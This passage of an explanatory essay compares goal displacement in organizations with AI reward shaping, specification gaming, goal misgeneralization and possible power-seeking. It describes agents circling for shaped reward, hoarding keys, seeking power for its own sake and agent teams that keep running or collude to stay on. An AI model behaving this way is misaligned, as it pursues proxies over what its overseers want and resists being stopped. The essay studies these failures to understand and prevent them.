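A proxy reward for the means can be a third of the terminal reward without doing harm if the wait for the terminal reward is short, but a long wait spreads the terminal reward over so many steps that almost any steady reward for the means is larger per step.

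Marklund and colleagues prove a general theorem: for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximizes the proxy gets the worst average possible in this small world, a loss of 1 a step, once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses the conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so when the minimum degree β is 0.1, it is enough that ε is below 1/30 and M is above 900. These bounds are cautious, as the example with M = 100 shows. Any particular version of the three-state example tolerates some conflation, though there are versions that tolerate as little as you like, so the theorem does not imply that slight conflation ruins every environment.

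Suppose people now stop wanting the terminal state, so that its true reward falls to 0. The best policy is then to stay in the common state and incur no penalties. The agent with a proxy reward of 5 will still stay in the instrumental state, because that state had already become its goal.

### How people's foresight gets into the reward

Designers sometimes deliberately reward progress, because an agent learns faster when it gets feedback along the way. Means and goals can also be conflated when a program learns the reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and pick the better clip in each pair. The program then searches for the reward function that best explains their choices, assuming that they compare the total reward visible in each clip.

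But people also consider where a clip ends. A chess player comparing two short sequences of moves will prefer the one that leaves a winning position, even if neither captures a piece. Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds the value of the last state to the reward earned before it. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the program learns the value function itself, up to a constant (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then does as badly as possible whenever M is greater than about 1.01.

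Oddly, this result implies that people's skill is part of the problem, because the better they judge which positions are promising, the more closely the learned reward matches the true value. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the reward learned from them is a mixture of reward and value. A method that modeled people's foresight could try to separate the two, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that the separation will ever be perfect, and the three-state example shows that even a small amount of value left in the learned reward can cause the problem. They also concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real reward functions exactly, and that the theorem covers only their example.

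### Which environments are prone to it

They expect the same trouble in any environment with two properties:

- some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often;
- other states have high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In other words, the goal is hard to repeat and the means is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first and for longer as treatment goes on. If a reward function learned from therapists' transcripts pays for each short abstention, the AI therapist can collect that payment at every session. A cured patient stops coming, so the cure puts an end to the payments. The therapist that scores best may be one that elicits short abstentions forever.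 (The same reasoning could apply to an agent whose terminal goal is its own shutdown, if it earns reward for steps toward shutdown and never takes the last one.)

Marklund and colleagues do not study organizations, so the following example is an inference from their model. A group that campaigns for a new law can win only once, but it can be close to winning year after year. Suppose donors give the group $1 million for each year in which the bill is near a vote, plus $5 million if it passes, and that a new cause takes eight unpaid years to reach the same stage. A group that wins promptly each time earns $6 million every nine years, or about $670,000 a year. A group that stays close to winning but never does earns $1 million a year. The donors pay for near-victories because they expect victories to follow, so their reward already includes the value of those expected victories.

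The model therefore predicts trouble where winning cuts off a group's income and near-wins can recur. It predicts much less trouble for a charity that performs cataract operations, because there is always another patient and one success can soon follow another. A bonus for winning helps only if it is large compared with the income the group would lose.

This comparison has limits. Many campaigners want the law for its own sake, whereas the agent in the model only maximizes its payments. Donors can also get tired of waiting. And a group that stalls because of its funding has not necessarily displaced its goal in Merton's sense. If donors stop paying for near-victories, a group that stalled for the money should get the law passed or find other funding. Merton's officials would keep following their rules after the rewards stopped, because they have come to care about the rules. The three-state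 agent is more like the group that stalled for the money. If its designers correct the proxy and it recomputes its best policy, it will leave the instrumental state at the next step.

### The bicycle and the boat

Engineers ran into this problem long before anyone proved a theorem about it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target. Learning both at once is hard, so they used shaping, a technique from behavioral psychology that rewards progress toward the goal. As Marklund and colleagues retell it, the agent earned reward for getting closer to the goal and learned to circle it at varying distances, collecting reward without ever arriving.

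Circling can pay if the agent gains something for every meter of approach and loses nothing for riding away. It can approach by ten meters, retreat by ten meters and approach again, and be paid each time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lack a particular mathematical form, and provided a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, which might measure how near it is to the goal or how many subgoals are complete. For each step, the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

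*γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state,*

where γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward that comes one step later.

If γ is 1, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. The bicycle gains ten for approaching by ten meters and loses ten for retreating the same distance. In the three-state example, a designer could use 0, 97 and 99 as the potentials of the common, instrumental and terminal states. The agent then receives an extra 97 for reaching the instrumental state, another 2 for reaching the terminal state, and −99 for returning to the common state. Staying in the instrumental state adds nothing, so the agent still earns −1 a step there, and the full cycle still earns 0.97. But the agent now gets a large reward as soon as it escapes from the common state, which gives it early feedback that it is doing the right thing.

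*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proved that adding potential-based rewards never changes which policies are optimal. It also includes a partial converse, which says that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. Whether such a change does harm depends on that environment. In the three-state example, a reward of 0.9 for the instrumental state is not potential-based and does no harm, but it would if the wait were ten times longer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the reward changes that leave a given task's optimal policies unchanged.

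Potential-based shaping solves the bicycle's problem, but the designer has to know which rewards are meant only to encourage progress. This is easy to miss, as in the boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described for OpenAI in 2016. They wanted an agent to finish laps of a racing video game quickly, and it earned reward for hitting targets along the way. It learned to drive in circles and kept hitting the same targets without completing the lap. Deducting the points whenever the boat went back would have removed the incentive to circle, but somebody would have had to realize beforehand that the targets were a means to finishing the lap.

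Problems can also arise when an episode ends with the agent in a high-potential state, because the agent never has to give back the reward for getting there. To prevent this, the designer has to give every ending the same potential, usually zero. A funder could use the same method by paying a campaign for each advance and taking the money back after each retreat, but few campaigns would agree to that.

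### The ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Shaping is harder to correct when a network has learned the reward function from examples, because the network outputs one number for each state and does not separate the part that stands for future success. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents' reward came from the predictions of a second network, the reward model, which learned from demonstrations and from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long.

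In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. One agent learned to climb to the top of the ladder and stay there. Marklund and colleagues point out that a video of the agent shows high predicted reward as it moves up the ladder, which suggests that the reward model had assigned the climb the reward that normally comes after it. In another game, *Private Eye*, a suspect was hiding in a window, and the agent moved back and forth below it instead of jumping up to catch him.

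Ibarz and colleagues found this kind of persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped them from learning further, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the games, the new agents did far worse than agents whose reward models were still learning. Their predicted reward rose over time while their actual score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning, someone could mark the useless behavior as bad as soon as it became common, which closed the loophole. The result is therefore less reassuring for systems that designers leave running unattended than for those they still monitor.

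The ladder is weaker evidence for the foresight explanation than it first appears. In most of these experiments, a program with access to the true game score but no foresight made the comparisons. Such a program probably also made them for the frozen models, since those came from the best of several runs. The reward model may have overrated the ladder just because climbing and scoring often appeared together in the clips.

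Ibarz and colleagues told human judges to consider only the outcome they could see, but the judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behavior. In *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained on human judgments did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's judgments. In *Beamrider* they did better, probably because the judges' preference happened to guide the agent well there.

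### Keys and chests

All of these agents were maximizing a faulty reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can end up pursuing a means even if its reward is correct. They used a maze with keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent uses up one key to open each chest, and it earns reward for each chest it opens but nothing for picking up keys.

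During training, the mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a sensible strategy. The researchers then put the trained agent into mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where it needed only half the keys. It went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

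This is a very clear example of an instrumental goal outliving its purpose. A key is useful only while there is a chest to open with it, so an agent that reconsidered the purpose of each key would have stopped collecting those it couldn't use. The trained network instead learned, as Langosco and colleagues describe it, to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than its training goal, so it scores badly. In the boat race, by contrast, the agent scored very well on a reward function that did not express what its designers wanted. Potential-based shaping would not help the key collector, because the reward for chests was already correct.

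It seems to have two causes. The first is that the agent never had to distinguish the means from the end during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the maze to compare the training goal with a proxy goal that also rewards keys for their own sake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, pursuing either goal leads to nearly the same behavior. With 10 keys and 3 chests, pursuing the proxy goal usually means taking long detours for keys that open nothing. An agent that trains only on mazes like the first gets almost no feedback about which goal is right.

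The other cause is that some goals are easier to learn. The agent reaches keys sooner and more often than it opens chests, so it gets more practice at picking up keys. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who care about food and love. They cite earlier work by Satinder Singh and colleagues, who found that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better at the true goal if it trains on a proxy. In that case, making the means into a goal may help until circumstances change.

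A related experiment suggests that more varied training can help. In the game *CoinRun*, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. The agents mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find it in the rest. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training on the altered levels without reward information.

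This may also apply to organizations, though that is again an inference. If so, staff who sometimes have to close a program or skip a procedure because it no longer serves its purpose should be less attached to programs and procedures than staff who have never had to. The bridge association's treasurer had spent twenty years following the two-signature rule in cases where it served its purpose.

It is less clear that the key collector had keys as a *goal*. Langosco and colleagues propose testing this by comparing how well an agent's behavior fits the pursuit of some reward with how well it fits a fixed rule that links what the agent observes to what it does. They ran the test only in a simple grid, with paths they had constructed for the purpose, and say the calculation becomes impractical for anything complex. Their agents were also small networks with no memory that chose each action based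 only on the current screen.

The word "goal" can be misleading when applied to the *CoinRun* agents. Each agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimates were highest when the agent stood next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the wall passable, an agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is hard to say which was the agent's goal.

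### Does training make power an end in itself?

Hoarding keys is harmless, but Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power concern ideal agents, has argued under the name TurnTrout that training could lead AI agents to hoard power in the same way. People will set up agents to complete tasks reliably, and training will strengthen whatever behavior completes them. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access or influence, so training will repeatedly reinforce actions that gain it. Turner sees "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits will favor power for the AI's own sake and not just for the user's benefit, in which case the agent would seek power for itself when it could.

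This differs from instrumental convergence, in which the agent seeks power because it calculates that power will help. The writer gwern objected that the distinction makes no difference. In gwern's view, a capable agent has to handle many kinds of tasks from many people, so it makes sense for it to keep some savings or buy a little extra computing power without knowing what it will need them for, much as people buy insurance. Gwern also argued that every agent must contain parts that simply act. For example, a muscle "intrinsically" contracts when a nerve signals it, but the movement still serves a purpose.

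In the discussion of *Intrinsic power seeking*, another reader paraphrased Turner as replying that gwern had it backwards. On this account, the agent as a whole wants power, and the small circuits have no desires and do not carry out the power-seeking part of some larger plan. gwern did not understand this answer and said so. A third commenter thought Turner was still describing an instrumental goal, but one that the agent would tend to overuse because it had worked so often before.

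The third commenter's version is the easiest to defend, and it is enough to produce the problem Turner worries about. An agent that seeks power only because it has calculated that power will help should stop when the calculation changes, but one that has learned to seek power because this usually worked may carry on, as the key collector did. It doesn't matter much whether we call that a desire or a bad habit. However, gwern is right that hoarding during ordinary work can't show which kind of agent we have, because more work may be coming and the hoarded resources may be useful.

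A better test would use an agent's last task. The evaluator could tell the agent that its operator will delete its workspace afterward, and offer a slightly better result on the task in exchange for the agent's spare computing power. If the agent believes this and cares only about the task, it should accept. If it refuses, it either doubts the evaluator or is keeping the computing power for some other reason. Repeating the offer with stronger evidence would help distinguish the two.

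Turner's argument is weakest where it moves from gaining power for a user to gaining it for the AI itself. The two can look alike in training if the agent always uses what it gains on the user's task, just as collecting keys for their own sake looked like collecting them to open chests. This means training might not rule out the wrong lesson, but it doesn't show that agents will learn it. In *CoinRun*, a few varied levels made a large difference, so much may depend on whether an agent's training includes tasks where extra power is useless and the agent should give it back.

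## Members with interests of their own

The treasurer who defended the two-signature rule and the agent that hoarded keys had both come to treat a means as an end. An organization can outlast its purpose even if none of its members change in this way. Its members get pay, status and companionship from it, and most of them wanted those things before they joined. These benefits can remain after the purpose is gone.

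Suppose the bridge association has 100 members who each pay $20 a year, and each gets $30 worth of satisfaction from helping the campaign. Eighty of them value the company at $5 a year. The other twenty have made close friends there and value it at $50. During the campaign, membership is worth at least $35 to everyone, so everyone pays. Once the bridge opens, the $30 disappears. The eighty would be paying $20 for $5 worth of company, so they leave, while the twenty stay. The average value members place on company has risen from $14 to $50, although no member's tastes have changed. An observer who thinks of the association as a single person would see its goal as having shifted from getting the bridge built to holding dinners.

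Dues have meanwhile fallen from $2,000 to $400. If the association has a paid clerk, the clerk now has a good reason to organize more dinners.

### Michels and the party officials

The classic account of paid staff comes from Robert Michels, who was active in the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. He chose to study a party devoted to equality because if a few officials came to dominate even that, they would probably do so in any organization.

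Michels begins *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his *Political Parties* (1911), by arguing that ten thousand members have to delegate because they can't meet every week, hear one speaker or investigate every quarrel. At first they control their delegates closely. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, a league's chief needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and could not negotiate with employers without written authority signed by every member.

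As the work comes to require law, bookkeeping and public speaking, members can no longer fill posts by lot or in rotation, so the party starts to train and pay specialists. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906. Michels reports that of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. He writes that those who went back were apt to resent the party. As Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) explains, the party offered its officials social mobility and relative affluence, so losing a post could mean losing a place in the middle class.

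Officials also become hard to replace, because they learn things in office that other members have no time to learn. After a while they regard the post as their own property. They can win arguments by threatening to resign, as 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies did in May 1906 when they disagreed with the rank and file about a general strike. The deputies gave up their seats, and all but three won them back. Leaders also absorb their rivals. When a socialist youth movement arose in Germany, the party and the unions took charge of it through a committee on which they outnumbered the young socialists eight to four. Michels summarized all this as a law: "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

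That law is about who rules, and it doesn't explain why organizations persist, since a small group of rulers could still close one that had done its work. Michels addresses persistence later in *Political Parties*, where he concludes that "from a means, organization becomes an end." In his account, the party avoided a bold campaign against militarism because it might have provoked the government to suppress the party. That would have put at risk decades of work and the livelihoods of thousands of officials.

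That passage mixes two motives that Merton later distinguished in bureaucrats, concern for a salary and pride in the work. Only pride involves a change in what officials want. Michels thought that holding office changed how people thought as well as what they earned, and he did not try to separate the two effects.

His evidence is rich but anecdotal. *The Iron Law of What Again?*, by the sociologist Darcy Leach (2005), found that after almost a century scholars still did not agree on whether or when his claim holds. The German party had also not achieved socialism, so it could not show what officials do after a victory. It did show that officials may avoid risks the goal requires, which is a reason to expect trouble later.

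### The printers who voted their leaders out

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two lasting internal parties that competed in elections, and sitting officers quite often lost. The researchers interviewed more than 400 members to find out why this union differed from most others.

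Part of the answer is that strong local unions had founded the national one and guarded their autonomy, so no central office controlled all the jobs and newspapers. Each party was also eager to expose the other's misdeeds. Printers worked odd hours and spent their free time with one another in clubs and sports teams, where they learned politics without the officers' help. And an officer who lost an election went back to a skilled, respected and fairly well-paid trade, while Michels's officials faced a return to factory work.

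This last point supports Michels's reasoning, although the union is an exception to his law. He argued that leaders cling to office because they have so much to lose, and the printers' leaders, who had less to lose, gave up office more readily. Lipset and colleagues agreed that organizations tend toward oligarchy and thought the printers' conditions were rare.

But *Union Democracy* doesn't show that democratic organizations find it easier to close. The clubs that kept the officers in check also gave ordinary members something to enjoy apart from wages and contracts. Even though elections can remove an oligarchy, many members of such a union would have the same reason to vote against dissolving it as the twenty friends in the bridge association.

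### A dam builder, a pension movement and a temperance union

After Michels, sociologists studied particular organizations in detail. The three best-known studies are often cited together as evidence that organizations come to exist for their own sake, though their findings were rather different.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines the Tennessee Valley Authority's policy of working through local institutions. Congress created the Authority in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. In agriculture, it worked through the state colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation and its better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decision-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The Authority gained local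 defenders for its electric power program. In return, its agricultural staff sided with the colleges against federal agencies that served poorer farmers, and the Authority retreated from its plan to keep wide strips of land around the reservoirs in public ownership.

So the "members" who change an organization's goals may come from outside, as the college men did, bringing their own aims and keeping them. Selznick also described a different process, which he called institutionalization. Talking About Organizations' *informal organization* explains it as tools and processes gaining an importance beyond their technical value. Institutionalization is closer to goal displacement. Neither process is an example of an organization outliving its goal, because the valley still needed flood control and power.

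The Townsend movement comes closer. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government pay $200 a month to every retired person over 60, provided they spent it within the month. According to *Townsend Plan*, his organization claimed more than three and a half million members by 1936. Congress had passed the Social Security Act the year before, and the Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement* reports some evidence that pressure from Townsend prodded President Roosevelt into proposing it.

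Messinger (1955), in *Organizational Transformation*, studied what was left of the Townsend movement after its membership collapsed. The leaders were raising money by selling products such as vitamins, and local clubs drew people in with recreation. He concluded that leaders and members had turned from the movement's mission to maintaining its structure.

This case calls for caution because card parties, quilting bees and raffles had filled Townsend meetings from the start, and the organization had earned money from license plates and buttons at the height of its campaign. *Townsend Plan* credits these methods to Robert Clements, the movement's chief organizer. The later clubs may have kept playing cards after the politics faded, rather than taking up cards as a replacement. As in the bridge association, the members who came for the campaign would have left, leaving those who came for the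 company.

Social Security also did not completely end the movement's purpose. The first monthly Social Security check, in January 1940, was for $22.54, about a ninth of what Townsend wanted. According to the Social Security Administration's *Excerpts From Francis Townsend's Autobiography*, Townsend was still campaigning for his plan in 1943, and Social Security did not overtake old-age welfare in size and value until Congress amended the law in 1950. A supporter who stayed in the movement during those years could have had a good reason to do so.

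The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which had campaigned against alcohol since 1874, helped achieve its main goal, national Prohibition, in 1920 and lost it with repeal in 1933. Most Americans then rejected the idea. Gusfield (1955), in *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, studied WCTU journals and reports, interviewed its leaders, and found that the union had not switched to promoting moderation or treating alcoholics, as an organization focused on survival might have done. Before Prohibition, it had presented temperance as a remedy for the troubles of the poor, but after repeal its writings expressed moral indignation at the habits of the upper middle class. Gusfield also traced the union's local leaders from 1885 to 1950 and found that they increasingly came from lower social classes.

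The WCTU gave up influence and respectability and kept its doctrine. This is evidence against goal displacement, because we would expect the reverse if survival had become its goal. The public had stopped supporting Prohibition, but the members had never held that goal on the public's behalf.

Half a century later, Rollins (2005), in *Have You Heard the Tramping of the New Crusade?*, observed WCTU meetings and conventions and surveyed and interviewed members. In 1999 the union still claimed 39 state unions and 450 local ones, and it owned a publishing house and a library. It also gave awards to restaurants that served no alcohol, including McDonald's, Burger King and Taco Bell, whose businesses had never depended on selling it. Rollins interprets this as goal displacement and argues that fellowship and ritual had partly replaced the members' original purpose, though shared religious belief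 and a continuing concern about alcohol also held them together.

Rollins builds on *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), in which Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker asked why some organizations survive for decades despite performing badly. They answered that different people depend on an organization for different things. Owners gain when it performs well, while employees, suppliers and neighbors may gain simply because it exists. If those who depend on its existence have enough influence, it can go on failing indefinitely. Rollins calls the WCTU "permanently dying" rather than "permanently failing" because other organizations were not succeeding where it failed, and hardly any were still trying.

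### Which movement organizations vanish

By the 1960s the standard view was that a successful movement acquires an office and a payroll, becomes cautious, and puts its own upkeep first. Zald and Ash (1966), in *Social Movement Organizations*, called this the Weber-Michels model and denied that it was a law. Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald (2012) recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* that the paper began as her answer to the final exam in his 1963 seminar. The exam asked for three or four propositions.

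Zald and Ash start from three kinds of incentive for belonging to an organization. Material incentives are money and goods, solidary incentives include friendship, respect and prestige, and purposive incentives are the satisfaction of advancing a cause one believes in. A company relies mostly on material incentives, whereas a movement organization relies heavily on purposive ones. This makes the movement organization unusually vulnerable to success, because winning takes away much of what it offered its members. In the bridge association, the $30 was a purposive incentive and the $5 or $50 was a solidary one.

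Several of their propositions say which organizations are likely to disappear:

| More likely to vanish | Less likely to vanish |
|---|---|
| Other organizations created it | It has its own links to individual supporters |
| Its goals are relatively specific | Its goals are broad and general |
| It aims to change society and relies mainly on purposive incentives | It aims to change individuals and uses solidary incentives |
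| It is inclusive, asking little of its members | It is exclusive, demanding long commitment and discipline |

The top two rows are explicitly about what happens after success. According to them, organizations with specific goals are more likely to close than those with broad goals, though this does not mean that organizations with specific goals usually close. Zald and Ash add that exclusive organizations tend to take on new goals.

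It should matter who created an organization. Suppose the county's merchants had set up the bridge association, lent it a clerk and paid its bills. When the bridge opened, they would stop paying and take the clerk back, and there would be no circle of friends to object. Such organizations probably also tend to have specific goals, since merchants who want a bridge have no reason to fund a general campaign for civic improvement. The two propositions may therefore overlap a good deal in practice.

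Zald and Ash expect the pattern Michels described mainly in what they call a becalmed movement, one that has neither won nor clearly lost. As enthusiasm fades, purposive incentives weaken and the leaders who control money and jobs matter more. By the early 1950s the Townsend movement fitted this description fairly well. Under other conditions, an organization might split, merge or become more radical, and Garner and Zald note that it could even become more democratic.

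The propositions are plausible, but they came from case studies that sociologists already knew, including those of the Townsend movement and the WCTU. The WCTU asked people to sign abstinence pledges and offered them fellowship, so it fits the right-hand column well, but it can't be used to test the propositions because it helped suggest them.

### Unitary and composite agents

A unitary agent bases all its choices on one set of goals. A composite agent has parts with goals of their own, and its actions depend on how those parts bargain, vote or obstruct each other. The ideal agents of decision theory are unitary by definition, while organizations are composite.

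An organization whose members have different interests may stay in a state only because it started there. Suppose the association can close or reopen only if both its clerk and its treasurer agree. The clerk wants it open, for the salary, and the treasurer would rather have free evenings. The clerk will block closing it if it is open, and the treasurer will block reopening it if it is closed. The association therefore stays as it is, even though no one in it values continuity for its own sake. A unitary agent that preferred one state to the other would end up in that state wherever it began. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) describes committees of this kind.

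Bargaining can break the deadlock. If free evenings are worth $500 to the treasurer and the job is worth $300 to the clerk, the treasurer can pay the clerk $400 to agree to close the organization, and both are better off. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes the related argument that the parts of such a system have an incentive to strike deals that make it behave more like a single agent. Organizations stay open where such deals are hard to make, perhaps because charitable funds can't be used to pay a clerk for agreeing to leave, or because the people who would gain from closure are scattered and have never met.

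For an AI system to persist in the way Michels describes, it would need parts whose goals do not derive from the system's goal. Those parts would also have to benefit from the system continuing to run and have some influence over whether it does.

A single trained model probably lacks parts with interests of their own. Its components may well learn different goals, as the *CoinRun* agent's two components did when they learned different substitutes for the coin, but neither of those components received anything for keeping the agent running. An official who helps save the party continues to earn a salary, whereas a trained network's circuits get nothing comparable, because reward shaped them during training and ordinary use provides no more of it. If such a model keeps going after its task is over, the explanations in the previous two sections are more likely. Running a thousand copies does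 not by itself create a thousand interests, because copies with the same training and instructions will pursue much the same thing.

Copies with different instructions are more like staff. Developers now often build teams in which one agent plans the work and others search, write code or check results. Suppose an operator tells one agent to finish a report and another to keep the team's computing account above $1,000. When the report is done, the second agent's instruction still applies, and it may go on looking for savings or asking for funds. It can do this without valuing the team, because it has what the first section calls a maintenance goal and no instruction about when to stop.

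Published work on such teams reports trouble with stopping. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic's engineers describe early versions of their system that started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and carried on when they already had enough results. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of several popular systems into 14 kinds, including agents being unaware of the conditions for ending the task and agents ending it too soon.

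These failures look more like confusion than self-interest. Agents with a stake in the team's survival would not stop early so often. Anthropic's engineers also got better results by rewriting the instructions, for instance by saying how much effort a question deserves, whereas a party leader could not have changed what the officials wanted by giving them new instructions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of agents go wrong. They can fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict because their goals differ, or collude when people don't want them to. The stopping problems are mostly coordination failures, whereas officials who protect one another's jobs are colluding. Evidence of Michels's mechanism in an AI team would also have to show collusion, with agents helping each other stay in operation because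 they are useful to one another.

The company that runs the model, however, is an ordinary organization. Its staff want their salaries, its investors want a return, and its customers may depend on a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with its new model, GPT-5. Many users objected, including some who had grown attached to the old model, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. People who valued GPT-4o kept it going, much as card players kept the Townsend clubs going, and this required no desire on the model's part. OpenAI still withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

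An AI system can keep running after its purpose has ended because the people around it benefit, even if nothing is wrong with its own goals. A business that earns money each month from an agent has little reason to point out that the customer's project ended in March.

### Whether organizations are good models of AI

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield think that AI designers can learn a lot from institutions. Their paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill in the missing terms. A robot that earns reward only for delivering boxes will knock the vase over. The paper concludes that designers should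 try to build systems that can fill these gaps the way a human community would.

The comparison also applies to goals that end. Someone hired to help with a bridge campaign understands that the job finishes with the campaign, even if the contract gives no date. An agent told to keep an account above $1,000 may lack that background. But the comparison is between a designer and a machine, so it supports only part of the analogy with organizations. Employers hire people who already have interests, while designers do much to determine what their systems will pursue. The analogy therefore holds much better for gaps in the contract than for personal interests such as the clerk's need to pay rent.

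In a 2023 essay on the "hot mess theory" of misalignment, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described a small survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked them by how coherently they pursue a goal. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. If that holds for future AI, advanced systems might resemble muddled organizations more than ideal agents. The survey is weak evidence for this because it had few participants, and their rankings may reflect how much easier it is to notice mixed motives in a university than in an ant.

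Yudkowsky, the best-known skeptic, argues in *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations lack most of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can divide up the work. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could not have played Go much better than its best player could alone, and when Garry Kasparov played chess against a worldwide team that voted on its moves, Kasparov won. Outsiders can often see a better strategy for a corporation's apparent goals than the one it is following, but they could not do this for a superintelligence as Yudkowsky defines it.

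Yudkowsky's comparison is mostly about ability, but it also applies to persistence. Organizations linger partly because no one in them can both see that the work is finished and make everyone stop. A system as capable as the one he has in mind would see at once that its work was finished. If it kept running, it would have a reason, such as residual doubt about its success, and the history of the Townsend clubs would be a poor guide to that reason. Present-day agent teams are much closer to the corporations in his essay. They divide up large tasks well but coordinate badly, and observers can often see what they should have done.

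For such teams, a fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations. An evaluator could give a team a project, let it finish, tell every agent that the project is over, and record which of them keep working. The agent that manages the account would have an instruction that expires with the project in half of the runs, and one that doesn't in the other half. If only the agents with the instruction that doesn't expire keep working, separate instructions are the cause, and the operator can fix the problem with one sentence. If the others also keep working, or ask for their teammates to stay switched on, something in the model's training is contributing, and new instructions may not be enough.

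## Closing down or finding a new goal after winning

Jobs and friendships make an organization harder to close, but some organizations close anyway. Others use the same staff, donors and branches to pursue something new. The cases below include both kinds, along with two where members or their critics disagreed about whether any work remained.

### Four that closed

The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 with the sole goal of winning same-sex couples the right to marry throughout the United States. The Supreme Court recognized that right on June 26, 2015. Days later Wolfson told a reporter, in a story carried by the radio station WEAA (2015), that the campaign was done and the right thing was to shut it down. He had always planned for the group to close once it won, according to HuffPost's *Freedom To Marry Shares Lessons From Victorious Equality Campaign*.

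Closing still took eight months. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015) describes the process. In January 2015, five months before the ruling, Wolfson promised employees at least three months' pay after the decision, with time to look for other jobs. That gave them less reason to leave early or to hope the work would drag on. After the ruling, the group closed its Washington office, removed the "donate" button from its website, helped staff find jobs at other nonprofits and arranged to give leftover money to its partners. Metro Weekly reported that most of the 30 staff would leave by December. Dallas Voice reported that the few who remained prepared records for Yale University, an oral history and a website of lessons for other campaigns. The group's last day of business was February 29, 2016.

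Wolfson thought the promise to close was one reason the campaign succeeded. That is plausible, since other groups had less to fear from a partner that would not compete with them for money later. Fundraising was also easy to stop. *Philanthropy’s Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) describes a movement that relied heavily on a few foundations and wealthy individuals. Wolfson estimated that private donors gave the whole marriage campaign $120 million, a figure Soskis considers rather narrow because it leaves out gifts to gay rights more broadly.

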